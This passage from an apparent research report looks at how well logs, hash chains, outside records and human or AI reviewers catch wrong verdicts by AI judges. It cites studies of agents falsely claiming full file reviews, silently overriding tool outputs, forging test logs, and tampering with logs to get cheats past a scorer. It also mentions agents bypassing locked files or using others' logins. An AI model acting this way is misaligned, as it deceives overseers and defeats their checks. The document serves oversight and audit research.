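All these experiments have to infer what influenced a model's verdict. That isn't necessary when a known rule makes the decision, so Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, could test explanations exactly. Software applied rules for public housing, food assistance, student aid and computer access, and 20 language models explained the software's denials. Arunkumar V then tested whether changing the facts named in an explanation could reverse the denial.

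In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough to bar them. A model correctly explained that the family's assets were too high. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, the software would still deny the application because of the home.

The general condition is simple. Let $R_1, \dots, R_k$ be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for a denial, leaving aside what the person is asking for, and let $C$ be the facts that the explanation names and the person may change. Changing those facts can reverse the denial only if

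$$C \cap R_i \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } i$$

The explanation has to include at least one fact from every independent reason. One true reason is enough only if it shares at least one fact with each of the others.

When Arunkumar V asked three AI judges whether the reasons in such explanations were true, they rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings were little better than chance at separating explanations whose named facts, if changed, could reverse the denial from those whose facts could not. When the question was instead whether changing those facts would reverse the denial, GPT-6 Luna separated the two groups almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.92, but Qwen3.8 27B scored only 0.67.

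The strongest models also wrote better explanations. When a denial had several reasons, their explanations passed the test in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest models. The strongest models' average fell to 84% when a denial had four or more independent reasons. An instruction to name every rule that caused the denial helped most of the weaker models considerably.

In this test the models were explaining a decision made by software, so it does not show whether an AI judge describes its own thinking accurately. But it applies well to a judge with a rubric. Suppose the judge rejects a bug fix that fails both requirements two and three, and the rationale mentions only that old files no longer open. The developer repairs that fault, and the judge rejects the fix again. A reviewer who checked only whether the stated reason was true would have approved the rationale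 both times.

A pass calls for the opposite test. If a fix must meet all five requirements, failing any one should reverse the verdict. So the company can give the judge a version of the code that fails requirement three by losing data when someone interrupts a save. If the judge still passes it, its statement about requirement three did not affect the verdict, however convincing it sounded.

### What a reviewer can find in one trace

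A reviewer with a single trace can find faults that appear as contradictions in the text. The clearest is a verdict that goes against the judge's own findings, as with the 200 rows of data. The reviewer can also notice when the judge openly gives a bad reason, such as the author's education, and can check a rejection against the rubric to see whether it covers every failed requirement.

The inputs recorded in the trace show what might have influenced the judge. If they include an earlier score, an expert's opinion or an author's name, the reviewer knows that the judge received it and has grounds to ask for a second run without it. The trace alone can't show whether that information affected the verdict, and a rationale that doesn't mention it doesn't mean it had no effect.

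When two verdicts are both defensible, a bias that tips the judge toward one usually appears only if someone changes a detail and reruns the case. These biases include preferences for recent dates, educated authors or the first answer in a pair, and the influence of an old score. They also include selective use of a principle, such as GPT-5.2's rule against active measures. To look for such biases, the company can swap the labels, reverse the order of the answers or delete the comment with the engineer's name. It should run the original and the changed version several times each.

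As with the human judges, this shows a pattern but not which verdicts the cue changed. The practical remedy is to remove the cue from the inputs and rejudge every case that contained it.

Reruns also reveal only the biases that someone thinks to test. An AI reviewer that reads the first judge's reasoning might suggest some, but *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that the best model for this depended on the type of bias. The paper's method for choosing a model requires knowing that type in advance, and a reviewer looking at a single odd verdict usually doesn't know it. Reading a few dozen traces and looking for what their inputs have in common is a way to decide, with little effort, what to change first.

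## What a log can prove about the checks an AI judge ran

A log can show which checks an AI judge ran, what it ran them on, and what the results were. It cannot show why the judge reached its verdict, but the record of checks is often enough to expose a false rationale.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. Software then searched the record of each run and counted a file as opened if even one line unique to that file had appeared in a tool's output. Even by this lenient measure, the models left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the model claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. An AI judge classified the wording of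 the reports, but the software identified the unopened files directly from the record.

The false claims hid real failures. Models that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for models that opened every file. The rates would probably be lower in easier work, because the researchers chose large, scattered sets of files after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior.

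This kind of comparison works only if each entry means what it appears to mean. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check agents' work, dropped 35 tasks taken from an older benchmark because the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. An entry for the interruption test in the bug-fix case should therefore contain the exact command and the raw output. It should also identify the code version so that a reviewer can tell whether the judge tested the submitted fix or an earlier draft.

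### How a hash chain exposes later changes

Even if the software writes an accurate log, someone could later change a failed test to a successful one. A hash function can expose the change. It turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint under a secure hash function.

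In a hash chain, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$ and $\|$ means "joined to", the fingerprint of that entry is

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

With the four test results in the bug-fix log, the chain works as follows:

1. The software writes the first result and computes its fingerprint, $h_1$.
2. It writes the second result together with $h_1$, computes $h_2$ from both, and continues in the same way to $h_4$.
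3. Someone changes the second result. Its fingerprint no longer matches the $h_2$ stored in the third entry, so a reviewer who recomputes the fingerprints finds the change.
4. To hide the change, the forger has to replace $h_2$ in the third entry. That changes $h_3$, so the forger must also rewrite the fourth entry.
5. The rewritten log ends in a different fingerprint. Anyone outside the company who kept the original $h_4$ can see that the two don't match.

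Without an outside copy of $h_4$, the forger can rebuild the whole chain. The last entry is also vulnerable, because no later entry contains its fingerprint. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone revealed the change at nine positions but did not reveal it at the final entry. It also did not reveal forks, in which an operator shows different people two versions of a log with the same beginning, because each version is consistent with itself. Storing a joint fingerprint for each batch of entries made changes to the final entry detectable, and publishing those fingerprints on a public blockchain made forks detectable.

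A digital signature shows who vouched for the entries. The writer of the log signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But a company that holds the secret key can also sign a rewritten log. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) therefore treats the keeper of the log as untrusted. The keeper must sign and publish a new fingerprint after every event, and outside auditors can demand proof that each fingerprint agrees with the earlier ones. Proving that one event belongs to a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data with an ordinary chain, but needs about 3 kilobytes with the paper's tree-shaped arrangement of fingerprints. Crosby and Wallach stress that someone must run these checks, since an operator who knows that nobody will audit an entry can change it without being caught.

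*Auditable Agents* (2026) grades log integrity on four levels: unprotected, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

### Events that nobody wrote down

In the bug-fix case, the four entries form a valid chain whether the judge skipped the interruption test or ran it somewhere the software did not record. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system.

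Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with a harness, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls and usually also writes its log. They gave the harness a hash chain and made the harness falsify each log while writing it. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash chain's verification.

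Logs also lose events by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. If a model sends more than one together, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that logs lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model, mostly for this reason or because the harness had rejected a call's arguments. Similarly, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that in July 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot could read a file without the access appearing in the audit log. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, asking for a summary without a link to the file was enough to cause this. A company that checked its log for tampering would have found no sign of it, because the entries had never been recorded. Microsoft later fixed the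 fault.

Comparing the log with a second record from a different source can reveal such gaps. Dai and colleagues kept a record outside the harness of all traffic with the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Anything only in the outside record was an omission by the harness, and anything only in the harness's log was an invention or alteration. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

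An outside record has to capture results where they are produced, before other software can change them. In another experiment, the harness changed failed test results to successful ones before the model saw them. The record of traffic with the model contained the same false results, but the record of processes included the exit code, a number that a program returns to signal success or failure, and this exposed all 11 falsified results. The system that runs an AI judge's tests should therefore record the results itself. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

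Models can also forge evidence. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures by coding assistants, includes a category for forgeries such as fake terminal logs. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 attack on the platform Hugging Face had tried to tamper with logs to make a scoring program accept their cheats. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether a line that looks like test output came from the test or from the model.

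### Fixing the claim before opening the log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) adapts a method that professional auditors use. Before looking at any evidence, the auditor specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle the claim and who writes each one, and the rule for deciding it. EU law requires high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, but it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

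The auditor then returns one of three verdicts. A claim that every action followed a policy is contradicted if the records establish a violation. It is supported if they show that every relevant action was recorded and complied with the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

The AI judge's statement that it tested all five requirements is too vague for this method. A company could make it precise like this:

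- Policy: under version 1 of the company's test rule, the judge must complete the named test for each of the five requirements, on the submitted code, before giving its verdict. Only tests on the company's test server count.
- Scope: this fix, from its submission to the verdict.
- Records: the judge's log, written by its harness, and the server's log, written by a server that another team runs.
- Decision rule: the claim is supported if the server's log contains all five completed tests by the judge, and contradicted if that log is complete but lacks one. Otherwise it is undecidable.

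Under its policy, the company counts only tests run on the server. If the server's log is complete and has no entry for requirement three, the judge did not satisfy the policy, even if it tested the requirement somewhere else.

Zhao and colleagues explain the method with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. Their example covers five states of the evidence, each with a counterpart in the bug-fix case.

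| State | Evidence about the emails | Equivalent evidence about the tests | Finding about the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings include an approval step | The judge's settings list five tests | Undecidable, because settings do not show what ran |
| B | Three separate logs agree about one email | Both logs contain the same completed test of requirement one on the submitted code | The judge tested requirement one; the other four still need evidence |
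| C | The agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the complete approval log has no approval | The rationale reports a test of requirement three, but the server's complete log has none | Contradicted |
| D | The agent's entry lacks a reference, and the approval log for that hour is lost | The judge's entry for requirement four does not identify the code, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for requirement four |
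| E | The agent's signed log verifies, but the mail gateway shows an extra email from a shared account | The judge's signed log verifies and shows one successful test of requirement two, but the server also shows an earlier failure from an account shared with the coding agent | Undecidable who ran the failed test |

Both C and D lack a record, but only C justifies concluding that the judge broke the rule. In D the test may well have happened, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate fault.

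If the reviewer has only the judge's own log, the claim about requirement three is undecidable. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this result by comparing two possible histories. In one, the judge ran the interruption test on the server but its harness failed to record it, and in the other, the judge never ran the test. The log is identical in both, so any rule that uses only this log and never gives a wrong answer must return "undecidable".

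The same reasoning gives three conditions for supporting a claim, and the first is that an independent record covers it. The judge's log could never support the claim that the fix passed every test the judge ran, because the harness might have left out a failure, as may have happened in state E. The claim about five tests is easier to support because the list is fixed, so five matching entries on the server are enough even if other tests went unrecorded.

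The second condition is that an approval must cover the exact action, including the details that determine its effect. In the email case, the policy requires an approval that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A system outside the agent has to record it, so a click in the agent's own chat window does not count. Similarly, if the company lets an engineer excuse the judge from a slow test, the approval should name the requirement and the version of the code. Otherwise, the judge could reuse it for a different fix.

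The third condition is that the log must be complete as well as unaltered. If the harness omits a failed test and signs everything else, the signature and the hash chain both remain valid, so neither is evidence about what was left out.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Zhao and colleagues have not tried the method on real audits. The proofs also assume that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. That assumption is risky for AI judges, given the forgeries described above, so a reviewer should look for the server's entry even when the judge's log contains the test.

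### Whether people can recognize verification in a trace

A reviewer might also want to know whether the judge verified its results, for example by repeating a test with a surprising outcome. This is harder to establish than whether a test ran, as a calculator experiment by Adeniji and colleagues shows. Models worked on arithmetic problems with a calculator that returned a wrong value on 15% of calls, usually off by one or two or with two digits swapped. In the main experiment, eight models produced up to 1,000 traces each.

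The models often replaced a wrong value from the calculator without repeating the calculation or mentioning an error. Among the faults where the researchers could tell which value the model had used, the share replaced this way ranged from 10% for Nemotron 3 Ultra to 85% for Mistral Large 3, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 57%. These figures are approximate because the researchers used software to search for phrases that acknowledged an error, and this missed any reasoning that a model did not return. Each time, the log correctly showed what the calculator had returned, but the model had used a different number. An AI judge could similarly log a failed test and continue as if the test had succeeded.

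A program labeled each trace according to whether the model had verified a result. It counted any exact repetition of an earlier calculation as a check. One of the researchers then reviewed some of the traces, and 81 of them allowed a comparison:

| | Reviewer found a genuine check | Reviewer found none |
|---|---|---|
| Program found a check | 4 | 12 |
| Program found none | 2 | 63 |

The two agreed on 67 traces, or 83%, but much of this agreement could be due to chance because genuine checks were rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

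$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if the labels were unrelated. The program found a check in 16 of the 81 traces and the reviewer in 6, so

$$p_e = \frac{16}{81}\cdot\frac{6}{81} + \frac{65}{81}\cdot\frac{75}{81} \approx 0.76$$

and kappa is about 0.29. A program that never reported a check would have agreed with the reviewer on 93% of the traces, with a kappa of zero.

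In the 12 traces where only the program found a check, it mistook other kinds of repetition for verification, including models stuck in a loop. In the two traces where it missed a check, the model had explained why a result was wrong without recalculating it. The reviewer could see the program's labels, which probably raised the agreement. But the reviewer also picked the traces, which were probably harder than average for the program to label.

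The program's rule was crude, but people also disagreed about whether the model had verified a result. Two annotators who saw none of the labels independently read 40 randomly chosen traces. They agreed on 30, and their kappa was also 0.29. The sample is small, but it gives little reason to treat any one person's judgment as correct.

The annotators agreed far more often on concrete questions. They gave the same answer for all 40 traces when asked whether the final answer was correct. In a separate set of faults, they agreed in 32 of 35 cases on which value the model had carried forward, but in only 24 of 42 on whether it had replaced the value silently. Reviewers can see in a trace that a calculation was repeated, but often can't tell why. A company would get more reliable answers by asking them whether a test ran twice and what it returned each time than by asking whether the judge "verified"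 its work.

### From a recorded result to the verdict

A log shows what a tool returned, which may be wrong. Adeniji and colleagues also gave five models chemistry questions that depended on energy values from a database. The models could not work out these values, and they used a wrong one in 681 of the 702 cases where the researchers could tell whether they had. The models repeated only 2 of 718 faulty lookups. Several of the same models had often repeated faulty calculations in arithmetic, so checking in easy cases is weak evidence that a judge will check in hard ones. The company should test the tools itself on cases with known answers.

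A log also doesn't show how much weight the judge gave each result. In the database case from Brown and colleagues, the judge counted the rows, examined their identification numbers and compared individual records with the original data. It repeated two of these checks when it reached the expert's note. All the evidence favored the work, but the judge still failed it. Someone who only counted the checks would have thought the investigation was unusually careful.

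In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, the models reported a planted defect 83% of the time when every line needed to identify it had appeared in a tool's output, but only 2% of the time when some or all of those lines were missing. So even if the bug-fix log did contain an interruption test and its result, the judge might have overlooked that result.

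## How well reviewers with a trace catch wrong verdicts

A reviewer may miss an error even when the trace contains everything needed to show that the verdict is wrong. Researchers measure how often people catch errors by giving them a mixture of right and wrong work and counting what they reject. Most of these experiments asked people to check answers or an agent's work, not an AI judge's verdicts. But the task is similar because the reviewer must decide from a record whether someone else's conclusion should stand.

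### Sensitivity and threshold

How many wrong verdicts a reviewer catches depends on how well the reviewer can tell them from correct ones and how much suspicion the reviewer needs before rejecting a verdict. Signal detection theory measures these separately. In its model, the reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each verdict and rejects those above a threshold. Wrong verdicts raise more suspicion on average, but some correct verdicts raise more than some wrong ones.

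If $c$ is the catch rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the reviewer's sensitivity is

$$d' = z(c) - z(f)$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. A reviewer who guesses rejects right and wrong verdicts equally often and has a $d'$ of zero. The threshold is

$$k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(c) + z(f)]$$

A positive $k$ means that the reviewer is reluctant to reject, and a negative one that the reviewer rejects readily.

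Take the earlier example of a reviewer who catches 60% of wrong verdicts and rejects 5% of correct ones:

$$d' = z(0.60) - z(0.05) = 0.253 - (-1.645) \approx 1.90$$

The threshold $k$ is about 0.70. Suppose this reviewer becomes more suspicious and catches more of the errors, now 80%, but gets no better at telling right from wrong, so $d'$ stays at 1.90. False alarms then rise to about 15%. If 5% of verdicts are wrong, the reviewer's accuracy falls from 93% to 85%. Someone who accepted every verdict would score 95%.

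Accuracy can also rise even when reviewers catch no more errors. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high school graduates AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 saw something different alongside the answers. The rates below follow from their reported results.

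| Shown with the answer | Catch rate | False alarms | Accuracy | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 39% | 54% | 0.19 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 48% | 35% | 56% | 0.32 |
| Explanation of why the answer is right | 42% | 25% | 58% | 0.46 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 53% | 32% | 60% | 0.54 |
| Full reasoning text | 45% | 24% | 60% | 0.58 |

The full reasoning text raised accuracy by about six points because people accepted more of the correct answers. They caught no more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. Arguments for and against the answer gave the same accuracy with a higher catch rate. Palod and colleagues conclude that only these two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports a weaker conclusion, since people who read the reasoning text could tell right from wrong about as well and differed mainly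 in being more trusting. Each catch rate rests on about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

### Checking a computer-using agent

The record of an agent that has spent several minutes on the web is much longer than an exam solution. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and records its steps as text and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

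In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and reviewed the results. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. Another participant believed the agent's account that it had put three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

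The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study used different tasks for each design, so the tasks may explain some of this gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable. The flowchart mostly showed the agent's plan, and a sensible plan is weak evidence that each step worked.

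For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers measured effects with Hedges' $g$, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual values. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

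| Measure | Old display | New display | $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Seconds to reject a wrong answer | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The accuracy figures correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the new display's two extra correct judgments came from two fewer false alarms. People found errors faster with the new display, but they were also surer of the wrong answers they accepted. The check marks may partly explain this, because the researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent claimed in its account that it was, even if the claim was false.

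These results show that the failures happen and suggest why, but the samples are too small to provide much evidence of how common the failures are. Even if we treat the 24 judgments as independent, 13 catches is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The interval for accuracy includes both a moderate loss and a large gain, so the study does not rule out that the new display made a difference. Many participants also redid the task in the browser, which few people would do for every verdict in a long queue, and this may have hidden a difference between the displays.

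### Experts who reviewed an AI judge

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) directly tested how people review an AI judge. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 teaching videos on their own, from 1 to 5 on ten qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Then they saw the judge's score and rationale for each quality, recorded how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the judge's scores with false ones at least two points away. They kept 26 of these planted errors for the analysis, all of which a viewer could verify from the video. The participants knew that the judge could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

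The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the judge's correct scores. This gives a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 1.13 and a threshold of 0.72, so they could tell wrong scores from correct ones somewhat but were reluctant to reject scores. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, they would have caught about 71% of the errors and rejected about 29% of the correct scores.

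Part of that reluctance comes from how Dong and colleagues counted. They treated an expert as rejecting a score only if the expert rated their agreement with it 1 or 2 out of 5, though someone who chose 3 may also have had doubts. A planted error had a 77% chance of getting a lower agreement rating than a correct score, compared with 50% for guessing, and this measure does not depend on the cut-off. The experts caught large errors more often, rejecting 55% of scores that were four points off but only 29% of those two points off.

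The experts changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases where the judge was right. An expert who has already given a fair score and disagrees with the judge's false one should keep the fair score, so these low rates don't necessarily mean that the experts missed the errors. But a company that stored only the final ratings would lose most of the evidence that its experts had objected.

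Reading the judge's real scores seemed to help the experts, whose average error on those items fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, the person who set the reference scores had considered the judge's comments, and the improvement was smaller (0.05 to 0.10 points) against references based only on the experts' first ratings. No group rated the videos a second time without the judge, so some of the gain may come from taking a second look.

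If reviewers with these catch and false alarm rates could reverse any verdict they rejected, they would reduce errors only when the judge was wrong in more than about 19% of cases. An audit that relied on their counts would miss more than half of the judge's errors.

### AI reviewers and false alarms

A company could give the trace to another model instead of a person. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 4,551 judgments from five AI reviewers on 19 restaurant recommendations from an assistant. Each recommendation either met all of a user's criteria or broke one. When it broke one, the AI reviewers always had a customer review that exposed the fault. They saw either no account of how the assistant had chosen or one of three increasingly elaborate accounts. In the most elaborate one, the assistant claimed to have rechecked the criterion that a wrong recommendation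 broke. The paper calls these accounts procedural traces, but they resemble a rationale more than a log because they contain only the assistant's claims about what it did.

The AI reviewers together caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail, despite the claims of careful checking. But three of the models rejected more good work when given elaborate accounts of how it was checked. When the customer reviews did not name the restaurant they described, Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of correct recommendations without an account and 96% with the most elaborate one. The false alarm rates of two other open-weight models rose by more than 20 percentage points. Those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 rose by 8 and 11 points, too little to establish a trend.

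Across the five models, accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because the models became more suspicious, with their threshold moving from −0.94 to −1.58. They could still distinguish good recommendations from bad ones as well as before ($d'$ went from 2.42 to 2.68). A company that saw only the accuracy figure might switch to a more capable model when it needed to make the existing one less suspicious.

About 60% of the false alarms included the objection that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated that objection and cut Qwen's false alarm rate with the most elaborate account from 96% to 65%. Even with the names, the three open-weight models rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts grew more elaborate. A common objection was that no review positively confirmed some criterion. Qwen's stated confidence gave no usable warning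 of its mistakes, averaging 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95 when it correctly accepted one.

Chen and colleagues calculate that, because of this suspicion, showing these models a detailed account is worthwhile only when a missed error is about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm, assuming half the recommendations are wrong. If only 5% are wrong and the models catch errors and raise false alarms at the same rates, the figure rises to nearly 300 times, because there are far more correct recommendations to reject and fewer errors to catch.

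AI reviewers of computer-chip designs have a similar weakness. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. It also checked 1,309 successful detections and found that 94% had identified the real defect. However, weaker models often caught a bug only because they rejected nearly everything, and some named defects that did not exist. A rejection is therefore better evidence of a bug when the reviewer can point to the fault.

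People may not respond to these accounts as the models did. No human took part in the restaurant experiment, and its conditions suited software because the disproving evidence was always among a few short excerpts, which a model can process in full every time. People skip screenshots and get tired, and Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Elaborate accounts may even have the opposite effect on people. The students who read a model's full reasoning became more willing to accept its answer, and Grunde-McLaughlin's participants took a reasonable process as a sign of a correct result. AI reviewers' near-perfect catch rate would probably also fall if the evidence were missing or buried in a long log, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

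### Hiding the verdict

Hiding a verdict until the reviewer has decided keeps the reviewer from deferring to it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) used this method to check three AI judges, each looking for one kind of misconduct by coding agents: using a colleague's login, getting around the protection on a locked file, or editing files when the user had only asked questions. A person read 30 transcripts with the same rubrics as the judges, without knowing the judge's verdict or which model had acted.

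The annotator and the judges agreed on all ten login cases and on eight of the ten locked-file cases. For the other two, the annotator answered "can't tell" because the transcript didn't contain enough evidence. Lim and Neo left both out of the comparison.

The annotator and the judge agreed on seven of the ten cases where the user had only asked questions. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments or documents, which the annotator did not consider serious enough to count. The rubric covered edits to any file, so Lim and Neo sided with the judge. An annotator who had seen the verdicts first might have gone along with them, and nobody would have learned that a person could read the rubric differently.

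But no one in this check saw the verdicts first, so it cannot show how much difference hiding them made. It also relied on one annotator and a few cases. Even agreement in ten out of ten cases is compatible with disagreement in about a quarter of similar cases.

Hiding the verdict also hides what the judge found. In the EduPanel study, a video about the cell division that produces eggs and sperm placed DNA copying at too late a stage. All 12 experts accepted the explanation when they rated the video alone, and one said they didn't know enough biology to judge it. The AI judge flagged the mistake. A reviewer can still use such findings after making an initial decision, as with the arbitrator's provisional decision suggested earlier. EduPanel's experts worked in this order, although the study had no group that saw the judge's scores from the start. Deciding blind does not make reviewers more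 competent, so it is most useful when they could judge the work without help.

### Overreliance on AI

People often rely on an AI system when it is wrong, which can cancel the benefit of involving a person. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people working alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI ($g = -0.23$).

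Two tasks in one of the experiments show how this happens. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. If so, human review will help least where an AI judge is more accurate than its reviewers, unless they can consult evidence that the judge lacked or didn't use.

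Explanations made no significant difference in those experiments, most of which predate today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to review 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone ($g = -0.35$). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. Both reviews measured overall performance, which can improve because people accept more correct advice, as it did in Palod's experiment, even if the catch rate doesn't rise.

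An explanation may make people more accepting because they treat its presence as a general sign of competence instead of evaluating what it says, as people did in research cited by *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). In a fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less. One wrote that they had to check the AI's claims because they didn't trust it. These correlations were fairly weak and don't show that lowering people's trust would make them check.

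Experience with a bad adviser often doesn't correct misplaced trust. Across four experiments, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted to the quality of an AI's advice only when the researchers told them the correct answers. Without those answers, a model that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Reviewers of AI verdicts are often in this position, because nobody tells them later whether the verdict they approved was wrong. A company could give them this feedback by mixing in cases with known answers and reporting the results to each reviewer.

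### When a trace helped

Presenting a model's reasoning better has helped people find errors in some experiments. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 university students check worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Some read ordinary text, while others could go through the solution step by step in one of three interactive displays. Accuracy was 73.5% with ordinary text and 85.6% with the best display, a diagram of how each value led to the next.

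That figure alone proves little, because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, better than the average in any group, so the diagram might only have made students more suspicious. But students also had to identify the faulty step, and their success rate at this rose from 66.1% to 85.2%. The solutions had at least four steps, so a guess would be right at most about a quarter of the time. The diagram probably helped students see the errors. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment gives little information about false alarms.

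Original source material can also be more useful than an explanation. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI-written explanation of why the fact was right. People with the paragraphs worked faster than people with the whole article and were about as accurate. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more of the wrong facts. Irons and colleagues think the full article may still be the safer choice for complicated questions.

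An explanation may help only reviewers who would otherwise do too little work of their own. In Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), *Justified or Just Convincing?*, 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems and were right 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with a justification. The students could do much of the mathematics themselves, and the small difference may be due to chance. AI raters that had to respond immediately improved from 55% to 85% when they saw the justification, but they also reached 85% without it when they could reason first.

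Zhu and colleagues then used AI raters to test whether better models write justifications that make errors easier to detect. The most accurate models' justifications were often among the least helpful, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to recognize. Rewriting a justification in a different style or adding statements of confidence did not help consistently. Comparing the solution with other attempts at the same problem did help, as did adding the results of an outside fact-check. Both methods brought in information that the original justification lacked.

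## Whether auditing a sample of decisions reduces errors

People can read only a small share of an AI judge's verdicts. A company might have them check a random sample, hoping to learn how often the judge is wrong and make its verdicts more accurate. The closest real test of this idea was at an American agency that audited its own human judges for years.

### An audit of veterans' cases

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from veterans who disagree with the Department of Veterans Affairs about their benefits, mostly disability benefits. It has about 90 judges, who must each decide 25 to 30 cases a week. A typical case file runs to thousands of pages. Veterans who lose can appeal to a separate court, which can send the case back to the Board.

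In 1998 the Board set up a quality review program to measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases the court sent back. A team of staff attorneys read a random 5–10% of draft decisions before the Board issued them. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft.

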